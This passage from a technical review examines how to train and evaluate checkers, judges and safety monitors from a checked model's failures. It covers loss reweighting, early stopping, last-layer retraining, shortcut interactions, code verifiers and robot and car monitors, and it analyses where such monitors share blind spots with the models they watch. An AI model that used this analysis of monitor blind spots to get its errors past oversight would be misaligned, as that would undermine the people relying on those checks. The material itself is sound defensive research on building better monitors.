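Flipping 5% of the labels in each class made no real difference. The weights should have mattered under the earlier calculation with e(x), because the correct answer was now uncertain. But the network could still fit every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

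The effect of the weights faded slowly when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the most strongly weighted models took more than 100 to settle. The weights may therefore still affect a checker that is fine-tuned only briefly.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to example weights that change during training. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Its simplest theorem covers a linear model with more parameters than examples, linearly independent inputs and squared loss. If the training error goes to zero, the model's final parameters depend on the data and the starting parameters but not on the example weights.

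Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The example weights change the combination, but the parameters can still move only in the directions those inputs span. Exactly one point they can reach fits every example, so training that fits the data ends there whatever the weights are.

For neural networks, the theorem also assumes a fully connected network whose width goes to infinity, a small learning rate, squared loss, and example weights that settle at positive values. Under these assumptions, weighted and unweighted networks that start from the same point end up giving almost the same output on every input. For the logistic loss used in classification, Zhai and colleagues prove the unregularised result only for linear models. They acknowledge that very wide networks may be a poor guide to ordinary ones, and that the theory assumes no early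 stopping.

A light penalty on the size of the parameters isn't enough to make the weights change what the network learns. If the penalised network still reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised network by at most a constant times √ε. To make a real difference, the penalty must therefore be strong enough that the network fits its training data noticeably worse.

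The two-example judge behaves the same way when we add a penalty of (c/2)(w² + b²), keep λ = 10, and train to convergence. With c = 0.001, the boundary settles at −0.15 and the loss on the ordinary example is 0.003. With c = 1, the boundary stays at −0.44, but the loss on the ordinary example rises to 0.43.

### The tail of the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, disagree about the cause. They blame the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls off exponentially as the margin m grows, and multiplying an exponential by λ only shifts it:

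λe^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln λ))

A shift of 2.3 is large when margins are around 1 but trivial when they are around 100. If the loss instead falls off as 1/m, where m is the margin, then multiplying it by a weight λ gives λ/m = 1/(m/λ). The weight therefore divides the margin by λ, and that effect doesn't shrink as margins grow.

Wang and colleagues use the logistic loss up to a margin m of 1 and a power of 1/m beyond it. They prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the direction training converges to depends on the weights. In the two-example judge, a tail of 1/m gives m₁/m₀ = λ^(1/3). With λ = 10, the boundary settles at −0.37 and stays there however long training continues.

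The cube root also affects the choice of λ. Wang and colleagues study a model with two clusters of very high-dimensional data, one with τ times as many examples as the other. They prove that the test error can go to zero if the rare class has a weight of about τ³. In the same model, the maximum-margin classifier can be wrong on at least an eighth of balanced test data. If failures make up 10% of the data, τ is 9 and the weight is about 729, whereas AdaBoost's rule gives a λ of 9.

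They then trained networks past 100% training accuracy on two unbalanced sets of pictures, one with 5,000 cats and 500 dogs and the other a small sample of CelebA whose rarest group had 33 pictures. On balanced test data, weighted training with the new loss was more accurate than weighted cross-entropy, by as much as 9%. Raising the weights to a higher power further improved accuracy with the new loss but barely changed it with cross-entropy. Training became unstable if the power was too high, so they stopped at 2 for CelebA and 1.5 for the cats and dogs. On the cats and dogs, a competing loss that also adjusts margins scored 2 points higher than the new loss after a thorough search of the competing loss's settings.

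*Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) analysed a related approach that changes the targets instead of the loss weights. The model must give examples from the rare group a larger score, and because it fits every target exactly, the difference remains at the end of training. For the two-example judge, a target of 10 for the failure and −1 for the ordinary example would put the boundary permanently at −0.82.

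Their data includes a misleading feature, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Emphasising the rare group made the classifier rely less on that feature, which lowered the error on the worst group but raised the average error. In a simulation with 190 common and 10 rare examples, the worst-group error kept falling until the targets differed by a factor of 19, the ratio of the group sizes. Beyond that, the common group had the higher error. So emphasis can help an overparameterised model if it is applied in a form that fitting the data doesn't cancel.

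### When the checker becomes a copy

Suppose the developer of a checker that works by disagreement uses the checked model's architecture, training data and starting weights, changes only λ, and trains until every example fits. In the setting of Zhai and colleagues' theorem, the checker ends up as a near copy of the checked model, however large λ is. It then makes the same errors, so it raises almost no alarms and has a miss rate close to 100%.

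Real networks will not match this exactly, but the arrangement is common. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same data share all three ingredients. Starting from different random weights prevents an exact copy, as the 78% agreement in Byrd and Lipton's experiment suggests. The checker then differs from the checked model by chance, and λ does not affect where it differs.

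A judge can't become a copy, because it learns a different task, but its weights fade in the same way.

The end point of training depends on the data and the network's starting weights, so those are what to change. Zhai and colleagues suggest improving on ordinary training with more data or a better starting point. For a checker, that could mean using a different pretrained network or adding failures collected from examples that the checked model never trained on. These added failures change the final network even without extra weight.

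### Stopping early, penalising size or discarding data

Early stopping preserves the effect of λ with the least compute, because a single training run supplies every possible stopping point. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss weights, the network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With loss weights, it had learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

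In their simplified mathematical model, weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency makes the network learn all the distinctions at the same speed, but the weighted and unweighted versions still reach the same solution. Early stopping therefore helps if the checker can learn what distinguishes the failures before it fits everything else, which may not happen if the failures are subtle. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping improved weighted training with both losses. Zhai and colleagues are less hopeful, and cite comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training even with early stopping.

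A strong penalty on the parameters also works, and training can then run to completion. But λ no longer has its plain meaning, since the same λ = 10 put the judge's boundary at −0.15 or −0.44 depending on c. Byrd and Lipton raise this objection too, and ask how to choose a penalty that gives the right weighting. In their experiments, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of it, though they could not determine why.

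One kind of resampling is equivalent to weighting. As Wang and colleagues point out, repeating each failure ten times is the same as giving it a weight of ten, and repeating points doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary. Just Train Twice repeats its failures, which helps explain why it did badly when tuning favoured long training and weak regularisation.

Discarding ordinary examples is different, because it changes which points the boundary has to avoid. If the two-example judge had another ordinary example at x = −2, discarding the one at −1 would move the final boundary from 0 to −0.5. Discarding also falls outside Zhai and colleagues' theorem, which requires every example to keep a positive weight. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, discarding part of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. Wang and colleagues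 found that discarding data from common groups was a strong baseline.

If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are failures, balancing the two kinds by discarding ordinary examples leaves only 2,000 for training. That may be acceptable if the ordinary examples are plentiful and similar, but it removes many of the examples that would have taught the checker when not to raise an alarm.

A loss with a heavier tail avoids this by keeping every example. It best suits a developer who wants to train to completion and has enough failures to tune both the exponent and λ. The proofs cover linear classifiers, and the evidence for networks comes from two small image tasks.

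### Retraining only the last layer

The remaining remedy is to train only a small part of the network, as Deep Feature Reweighting does with balanced groups. Automatic Feature Reweighting, by Qiu and colleagues, instead weights each held-out example in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label. At γ = 4.4, an example that the network got completely wrong counts about 80 times as much as one it got completely right, ignoring a correction for class sizes. A penalty also keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

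| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, automatic | Worst group, balanced groups | Fall in average accuracy, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 3.1 points |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 82.0% | 88.3% | 4.3 points |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 73.4% | 74.7% | 1.0 point |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 68.7% | 70.1% | 2.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 4.4% | 56.0% | 59.8% | 25.2 points |

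The chest X-rays come from two sources, and the network had learned to use marks left by the machines to predict pneumonia. Changing only the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 4.4% to 56.0%, so the earlier layers must have contained some useful signs of the disease. The large fall in average accuracy suggests that the network had relied heavily on the marks.

Tuning is also easy. On Waterbirds, any γ from 0 to 30 beat ordinary training, and five pictures with group labels were enough to choose the settings almost as well as the full validation set.

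Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out when weights matter in this setting. They assume two classes with normally distributed features and a last layer trained with squared loss. If there are fewer features than retraining examples, the layer usually can't fit every example, so the weights keep their effect. But when data is limited, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is larger than the ratio of their sizes. If failures are 10% of the data, that weight is 9 with unlimited data, 17 with ten examples per feature, and 33 with about seven.

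With five examples per feature or fewer, no weight equalises the errors. In general, a weight can equalise them only if the number of failures exceeds half the number of features. The last layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 features, so by this rule the retraining set needs more than 1,024 failures. Real features overlap, which lowers the requirement, and Stromberg and colleagues use a smaller effective number of features when they apply the theory to images. When there are enough failures, weighting gives lower errors than discarding data.

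A new last layer can't supply features that the earlier layers never learned, however its weights are set. Qiu and colleagues rely on the finding that a network learns the useful features as well as the misleading ones in ordinary training. That holds for birds and backgrounds, but a failure that remains after extensive testing may exist because the network never learned to represent the relevant detail.

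Results on CelebA suggest that retraining the whole network may improve worst-group accuracy more than retraining only the last layer. Correct-N-Contrast, a method that Qiu and colleagues use for comparison, trains a second network to give similar features to examples with the same label on which the first network's predictions differed, and dissimilar features to examples with different labels but the same prediction. It reached 88.8% on the worst group, compared with 82.0% for automatic reweighting, but took over six times as long as ordinary training. For a checker, it would take less compute to retrain the last layer of a different pretrained network, whose earlier layers may have kept what the checked model lost, but none of these experiments tested this.

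### Testing whether λ did anything

A developer can find out whether the weights worked by training the checker twice:

1. Set aside labelled examples that neither network trained on, including as many of the checked model's failures as possible.
2. Train one checker with λ = 1 and one with the chosen λ. Use the same data and starting weights, and give both the same amount of tuning.
3. Adjust each checker's alarm threshold until both have the same false-alarm rate on the held-out data. For a checker that does the same task as the model, the alarm can depend on how little probability it gives to the model's answer.
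4. Compare their miss rates on the held-out failures.

If the miss rates are the same, the weights did nothing, and λ = 1 would have been just as good.

The third step matters because a weight can appear to work when it has only moved the threshold. In an example calculated from Stromberg and colleagues' formulas, failures are 10% of the data, there are ten retraining examples per feature, and each class is centred two standard deviations from the midpoint between the two classes. An unweighted judge misses 21% of the failures and flags 0.2% of the right answers. With a weight of 17, both figures are 5%, which looks like a large improvement. But if the unweighted judge's threshold is moved until it also flags 5% of the right answers, it misses only 2% of the failures.

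So at the same false-alarm rate, the weighted judge is worse, because uneven weights leave fewer effective examples to learn from. This model has no misleading feature to unlearn. When there is one, as in Lai and Muthukumar's analysis, giving some examples more weight can improve how the checker ranks inputs, and that improvement would remain after the third step.

Confirming a small difference between the weighted and unweighted checkers takes several training runs. Suppose the unweighted checker misses 80 of 200 held-out failures and the weighted one misses 70. If the weighted checker catches 25 that the other misses, and misses 15 that the other catches, the net gain of 10 has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily explain it. Different random starting points add further variation between runs.

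It also helps to repeat the comparison on copies saved during training. If a difference appears after three epochs but is gone after fifty, the effect of the weights has faded, and the developer can stop training earlier or change the loss. Testing how either checker handles new kinds of input requires a separate test set, because held-out failures of familiar kinds don't measure this.

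## Testing whether shared failures fell or moved to new inputs

A checker can get better at catching held-out failures of familiar kinds and still miss new kinds. There are good arguments both for and against expecting the improvement to carry over to new inputs.

### The case for reduction

One cause usually produces many failures. A network that classifies Waterbirds pictures by background mistakes a duck in a forest for a landbird, and it will make the same mistake with a duck in a car park. Even if the failure set contains no car parks, a checker that learns from the forest pictures to look at the bird will also catch the car-park failure, because a duck looks much the same in both places.

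Suppose the checked model's chance of error, e(x), depends on the input x only through some cause z(x), so that e(x) = g(z(x)). In Waterbirds, z(x) could be whether the bird and the background point to different labels. A checker that learns g can estimate e(x) correctly for any input whose z(x) is familiar, however unusual the input is in other respects. It needs to train on new failures only when the checked model starts to fail for a new reason.

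A checker that memorised its failure set would do no better on new inputs. But when many failures share a cause, learning that cause is often easier than memorising each example. The example weights also help by making the checked model's shortcut a poor predictor of the label.

Some error detectors keep working on new inputs. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies language models that mix up which fact in a prompt belongs to which entity. It fits a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, then freezes it and changes the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material, one at a time. Under each change, the probe beat the model's own confidence on all six models tested, by 0.100 on average (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). This is weaker evidence about a separate checker, because a probe depends on the model it reads.

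### The case for relocation

Upweighting only changes the weight of examples already collected, so it does nothing for kinds of failure missing from the failure set. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use the term *attribute generalization* for cases where an attribute, such as a type of background, appears in use but never in training. They tested 20 algorithms, including Just Train Twice, on 12 datasets. The algorithms improved accuracy on neglected groups under some types of shift but not others.

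Where a checker has no relevant examples, its behaviour comes from its architecture, its pretraining and what it learned from ordinary examples. It often shares all of these with the checked model. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that even networks with little in common can rely on the same misleading cue, in this case a watermark. Many of the pictures of cartons in ImageNet's training data carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

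Across all the models Li and colleagues tested, adding a watermark lowered overall accuracy by 10.7 points on average but raised accuracy on real cartons by 26.7 points. The models had learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a carton. CLIP models learn from captioned web pictures instead of ImageNet's labels, but their accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in a web dataset used to train some of these CLIP models. If a failure set contained no watermarks, no value of λ would correct this reliance on them, and basing the checker on a different pretrained network might not help either.

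Developers also can't tell from training data which cues will remain reliable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a result by Lin and colleagues that two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. A developer needs other information to choose between them.

If these arguments hold, training should produce concentration, because the miss rate on new inputs would not change. Displacement could also occur, either because the false-alarm rate is fixed or because training removes a cue that happened to help on new inputs.

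### Adding a new region to the three-region example

In the earlier example with three kinds of input, the checked model was wrong on 7.6% of all inputs. A checker with λ = 1 left coincident failures on 4.6% of inputs, and one with λ = 9 left 1.6%. Now suppose that in use a share s of the inputs comes from a new region where the checked model errs 40% of the time, and that neither checker ever raises an alarm there. Coincident failures are then

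The weighted average is (1 − s) × 4.6% + s × 40% with λ = 1, and (1 − s) × 1.6% + s × 40% with λ = 9.

With s = 5%, this gives:

| | On familiar inputs | In the new region | Total | New region's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 31% |
| λ = 9 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 57% |

This is concentration. The total falls by almost half, yet more than half of what remains is in the region that neither checker knows.

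Suppose the λ = 1 checker would have caught half of the new region's errors, and training with λ = 9 removed that ability. This is displacement for any value of s, but the total error rate doesn't show it when s is small. At s = 5%, the λ = 9 checker still looks better, with 3.5% uncaught errors against 5.4% for λ = 1. The two are equal when 3(1 − s) = 20s, which gives s of about 13%. When a quarter of the inputs come from the new region, the λ = 9 checker leaves 11.2% uncaught and the λ = 1 checker 8.5%.

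This comparison is unfair in one respect, because on familiar inputs the λ = 9 checker raises false alarms 14% of the time and the λ = 1 checker only 2%. A fairer comparison uses the improved checker from the same example, which could distinguish two kinds of input within the middle region. At a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, it left coincident failures on 2.1% of inputs, while the original checker left them on 4.0%. If weighting produced this improvement but made the checker miss every error in the new region, where the original would have caught half, the weighted checker would be worse overall once s passed about 9%.

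Even that figure holds only if the original checker catches those errors without raising extra false alarms. If it caught them by flagging a random half of the inputs in the new region, it would also raise false alarms on 30% of the region's inputs. A tester therefore has to match the false-alarm rates on the full mix of inputs seen in use, including the new ones.

### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

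Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to find out what happens when training data contains more than one shortcut. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and each of these matches the car type in 95% of training pictures. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

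Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when the background, the object or both were unusual. They found that methods used to remove shortcuts, including some designed for that purpose, often made a network rely less on one shortcut but more on the other.

Alavi uses a simple linear model to theorize about when this happens. Each input has a core feature, such as the car itself, and several shortcuts. If a feature points to the correct label with probability ρ in training, its *salience* is ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The trained model classifies an input correctly if the saliences of the features that point to the correct label add up to more than the saliences of the rest. *Covering* a shortcut means training on edited inputs in which it points to the correct and wrong labels equally often, which lowers its salience to zero.

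For example, let the core feature be right 90% of the time (salience 2.2), shortcut A 80% (1.4) and shortcut B 95% (2.9). For inputs on which the core feature is right, the totals are:

| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing covered | A covered | B covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Only A | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Only B | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| A and B | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

Covering A makes the model fail on inputs where only B misleads, because A had been helping to outweigh B there. In general, covering a shortcut makes the model go from right to wrong on a group of inputs if the shortcut pointed to the right answer there and the old total was positive but no larger than the shortcut's salience. But the worst group never gets worse. Here its total rises from −2.1 to −0.7 or 0.8.

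Alavi analyses one model at a time, but the same table shows what could happen with a checked model and its checker. Suppose the checked model has nothing covered. It fails only on the inputs in the table where both shortcuts mislead. A checker with A covered fails on those inputs too, so it catches none of the errors. It also raises false alarms where only B misleads, because it contradicts the checked model's correct answers. A checker with B covered is right in all four rows, so it catches every error. Training on failures could therefore remove all the shared errors in this example or none, depending on which shortcut it weakens.

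New mistakes by a checker count as coincident failures only where the checked model is also wrong. An ordinary second network that makes exactly the same mistakes as the checked model would miss all of those errors, so weighting can't make the misses any worse than that network's. Weighting can still do harm indirectly, because more false alarms force the developer to set a stricter threshold, so the checker catches fewer errors elsewhere. A checker trained on failures can also do worse directly than a second network that makes different mistakes, since that network might have caught some of the errors the checker misses.

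Upweighting resembles partial covering. In this model, giving weight λ to every example on which shortcut A misleads divides A's odds by λ, so its salience falls by ln λ. In the example, λ = 4 brings A's salience to zero, and λ = 9 makes it negative, so the network treats A as evidence for the opposite label.

Experiments on neural networks mostly agree with the theory. Alavi added four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, to pictures of cats and dogs and trained networks with every combination of them covered. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. But groups in which only covered shortcuts misled lost 8.5 points, although the theory predicted no change. With eight shortcuts, covering four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead, and none of the 15 such groups improved significantly.

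That setting is extreme because the animal itself was a weaker cue than any of the shortcuts. The losses were much smaller when a network pretrained on ImageNet classified photographs of birds with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered and to 85.8% with the watermark covered.

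Just Train Twice gives a similarly mixed result on UrbanCars. In Alavi's tests, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.0% to 71.2%. If the resulting network checked the ordinary one by flagging disagreements, it would miss at most 36% of the ordinary network's errors in that group. Just Train Twice also closed the gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects to 16.4 points.

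Wrong labels do more damage while some shortcuts remain uncovered. By Alavi's formula, the model in the example above with only B covered starts to fail on its worst group once the core feature contradicts the label in 12.5% of training examples, as it would in randomly mislabeled ones. With both shortcuts covered, the limit is 50%. In the earlier calculation for failure sets, upweighting by λ = 20 gave wrong labels 21% of the total weight, which would exceed the 12.5% limit.

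Failures can also help a developer find the shortcut and then produce new examples without it. Alavi's system compares a model's mistakes with its confident successes, uses language models to suggest what differs, and edits the pictures accordingly. When the system could choose among exact edits prepared in advance, accuracy on the worst group reached 93.5% on Waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars. With edits made by an image generator, it reached 80.0% and 72.0%, almost the same as Just Train Twice in the same tests. Many of the generated edits failed to change the background. The system could often identify the shortcut from the mistakes, which supports the case that shared failures fell rather than moved, but the gain depended on the quality of the new examples.

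### A fair test

A test that can distinguish reduction from concentration and displacement needs new kinds of failure, and it needs controls that show what an ordinary second network would have caught:

1. Sort the checked model's known failures into families by cause. Withhold several whole families from the failure set, from tuning and from the choice of threshold.
2. Train the weighted checker and an unweighted control that differs only in having λ = 1.
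3. Train another unweighted control that starts from different pretraining or uses different data.
4. Draw test inputs as they arrive in use, whether or not the checked model fails on them. Add inputs from the withheld families, including some that the checked model gets right.
5. Set the alarm thresholds so that all the checkers have the same false-alarm rate over the mix of inputs expected in use.
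6. Count coincident failures separately on familiar inputs and on each withheld family.

If the weighted checker leaves fewer coincident failures than the λ = 1 control on familiar inputs, the next step is to compare the two on the withheld families. If the weighted checker leaves fewer there too, it reduced shared failures overall. If it leaves the same number, the remaining shared failures are more concentrated in the withheld families. If it leaves more, shared failures were displaced to those families.

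Withholding a family of failures from every part of a checker is hard. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a robot monitor with two parts, a world model that predicts the results of an action and a risk head that estimates the danger. If the family is withheld only from the risk head, the test shows only whether the head memorised the labels, because the world model has still seen that family. A stricter test withholds the family from both parts. Few developers can do this with a large pretrained network, because its pretraining data may have included similar inputs. Comparing that network with the unweighted control is still fair, because both had the same pretraining.

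*CheckVLA* also includes harmless changes to what the robot sees, including some kinds that the risk head never trained on, and keeps the alarm threshold fixed. New inputs that the checked model gets right are useful because a monitor that raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar would do badly on them.

Using new inputs to set a checker's threshold can make the checker look better prepared for them than it is. *ReAP* (2026), another study of robot monitors, withheld three of ten tasks from training but used some runs of those three tasks to set the thresholds. A developer can't do that for an unforeseen task. Even with this help, the monitor trained on failures only modestly outperformed the best alternatives. It's therefore worth also reporting results with thresholds chosen on familiar inputs alone.

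A control with different pretraining may be hard to beat. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable one language model's answers were according to a second model that had not been trained to find errors. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty.

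The second model didn't need to be more capable for this to work on MMLU. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from another family, the figure was 90%, compared with 50% for OLMo's own uncertainty. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems, and all the models had at most 8 billion parameters. Still, if a network from another family catches as many errors without being trained on the failures as a network that was, the failure set has added nothing useful.

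The test set should include unselected inputs as well as failures. In Qi and Wang's vision-language experiment, training on unfiltered failures greatly improved accuracy on held-out failures but lowered it on unselected pairs. Testers should also report the number of coincident failures alongside the miss rate, because *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) found that as the monitored system improved, its monitor accepted fewer failures in total but a larger share of those that remained.

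### How many labelled examples the test takes

On a random sample of 2,000 inputs from the original three-region example, the checked model would make about 152 errors. The λ = 9 checker would miss about 32 of them, a miss rate of 21%. The standard error is √(0.21 × 0.79 / 152), or 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends roughly 6.5 points on either side.

If the new region supplies 5% of a random sample of 2,000 inputs, the sample contains 100 inputs from that region and 40 errors. A miss rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 15 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 6.5 points takes about 230 errors, or 570 inputs from the region, and a random sample would need more than 11,000 inputs to include that many. Sampling the new region separately, then weighting its results by its real share of the inputs, requires fewer inputs.

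Comparing two checkers requires even more errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 50% to 40%, a tester needs about 385 errors per checker if the two are tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same inputs usually requires fewer errors, because some are hard for both checkers and some are easy for both.

The number of withheld families also matters. A thousand errors from one family give a precise miss rate for that family but little information about other families. If the test withholds five families and the weighted checker does better on all five, that is fairly strong evidence, because two checkers that were equally good on new families would produce this result by luck only once in 32 tests. Doing better on four of the five would not be strong evidence, because luck would produce at least four about one time in five.

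### The closest evidence: verifiers for code

No published experiment seems to have trained checkers with and without upweighting and compared the failures each shares with the checked model on new kinds of input. The closest evidence comes from programs that repair software.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model to fix reported bugs and to write tests that expose wrong fixes. Each test accepts a fix that passes it and rejects one that fails. They first fine-tuned the model on recorded repair attempts, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for tests that rejected wrong fixes.

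Most of those wrong fixes were artificial. Preset rules made simple changes to a fix, such as altering a boundary value, and a separate language model wrote subtler changes. The training also used wrong fixes from the model's other attempts at the same bug. Fixes counted as wrong if they failed an official set of tests.

The researchers then tried the verifiers on wrong fixes from four sources, for bugs that they had kept out of training:

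| Source of the wrong fixes | Rejected by original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Misses removed by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar alteration rules | 72% | 80% | 91% | 55% |
| Rules withheld from training | 64% | 73% | 84% | 41% |
| A language model withheld from training | 58% | 68% | 79% | 34% |
| Real wrong fixes by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% | 32% |

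(The last column compares the miss rates before and after reinforcement learning.)

From the first row to the last, the share of wrong fixes that the fully trained verifier catches falls from 91% to 74%. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline to the wrong fixes becoming less like those in training. But the original model, which had none of this training, declines even more, from 72% to 51%. That suggests the real wrong fixes are harder to detect, whether or not a verifier has trained on something similar.

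The change within each row is better evidence of what training did. Reinforcement learning improved rejection by 11 or 12 points for every source, so the results show neither displacement nor pure concentration. The misses did become somewhat more concentrated, because the share removed ranged from 32% to 55% across sources. If all four sources were equally common, real wrong fixes would make up 32% of the misses before reinforcement learning and 36% after it.

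The verifier accepted 80% of correct fixes overall after reinforcement learning, up from 72% after fine-tuning, so it wasn't simply rejecting more of everything. Its rejection rate also depends on which wrong fixes it judges. It rejected 87.4% in another collection, which contained real wrong fixes from several systems.

The improvement carried over to other collections of bugs. On three of them, the share of wrong fixes the verifier accepted fell from 21.1% to 11.1%, from 18.1% to 11.3% and from 20.9% to 12.7%.

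A further comparison shows that the choice of training failures mattered a great deal. It varied how the system generated the wrong fixes, and then tried the finished tests on newly generated ones:

| Wrong fixes used in training | Training cases with every wrong fix caught | New wrong fixes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 100% | 66% |
| With an untuned model of the same size as the verifier | 99% | 71% |
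| With a model related to the verifier | 95% | 78% |
| With a strong separate model | 88% | 85% |

The verifier that did best in training did worst on new wrong fixes, so anyone who looked only at the errors used in training would have chosen the wrong verifier.

These results suggest that training on failures reduces them rather than moving them to new inputs, but they don't test upweighting. The system generated many new failures, and the improvement may come from their variety, which upweighting existing failures can't add.

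### Checking another model's outputs

A checker trained on one model's failures might learn that model's quirks instead of what makes an answer wrong. Testing it on another model's outputs helps show which it learned. Mohsin and colleagues paired the original and trained versions of their verifier with both versions of their fixer, the model that writes the fixes. The trained verifier raised the accuracy of selecting a fix by 14 percentage points with either fixer, from 52% to 66% with the original and from 58% to 72% with the trained one. But both fixers started from the same network, so they probably shared many failures.

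In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested whether checks improved on one model's answers also work on an unrelated model's answers. A language model writes short Python functions that check whether an answer is correct, then improves them after seeing some of their mistakes on answers by GPT-4.1. After 20 rounds, they applied the best set of checks, unchanged, to answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They repeated this with five language models as the writer of the checks.

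The table gives the average improvement in F1 over each writer's first attempt, calculated from the published scores:

| Task | On GPT-4.1's answers | On Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 24 points | 22 points |
| Programming | 17 points | 15 points |
| Calling software functions | 39 points | 11 points |
| Following detailed instructions | 22 points | 23 points |

Nearly all of the improvement carried over on three of the tasks, but most of it disappeared on function calls. For that task, lessons from GPT-4.1's mistakes improved GPT-5.4's checks from 30.1 to 85.1 on GPT-4.1's answers, but the checks stayed at 49.7 on Gemini's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks for the same task improved from 23.7 to 74.3 on Gemini's answers. So transfer depended on which checks a writer happened to find as well as on the task.

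The scores on GPT-4.1's answers may be too high, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used those same answers to choose the best checks. F1 combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, so the miss rate could have changed differently from F1. Gemini was tested on the same benchmarks as GPT-4.1, so the experiment shows transfer to a new model's mistakes but not to new kinds of problem.

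## Retraining the checker when the checked model changes

A checker's miss rate depends on both the checker and the checked model, so it can change when developers update only the checked model. An update removes some failures, leaves others and often creates new ones, and the checker may be much better at catching some kinds of failure than others.

Suppose a checked model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, of which 80 are easy to catch and 20 are hard. The checker misses 10% of the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones. The table compares two possible updates.

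| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Coincident failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Update removes 60 easy errors | 20 | 20 | 14 | 35% |
| Update removes 60 easy errors and adds 15 hard ones | 20 | 35 | 23 | 42% |

Both updates raise the miss rate, but only the one that adds hard errors increases coincident failures, even though the model now makes 45% fewer errors. Coincident failures can't increase if an update only removes errors and the checker treats the remaining ones as before. The robot monitor in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* followed this pattern, with a higher miss rate but fewer coincident failures.

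How the checked model's mix of failures changes depends on why the model changed. Its developers may update it for reasons unrelated to the checker, train it on outputs the checker rejects, or retrain both networks in turn.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

An unrelated update can make the whole system worse. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. The controller, a neural network, learned to drive by trial and error, and they saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor did not learn and stayed the same throughout. It used LiDAR, a laser scanner that the controller did not have, to estimate the distance and speed of objects ahead, and it braked when a crash seemed close.

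Terrosi and colleagues combined 150 routes, four traffic settings and four random seeds into 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash, so that it was tested on the same accidents the controller had caused.

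| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Share of crashes not prevented, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
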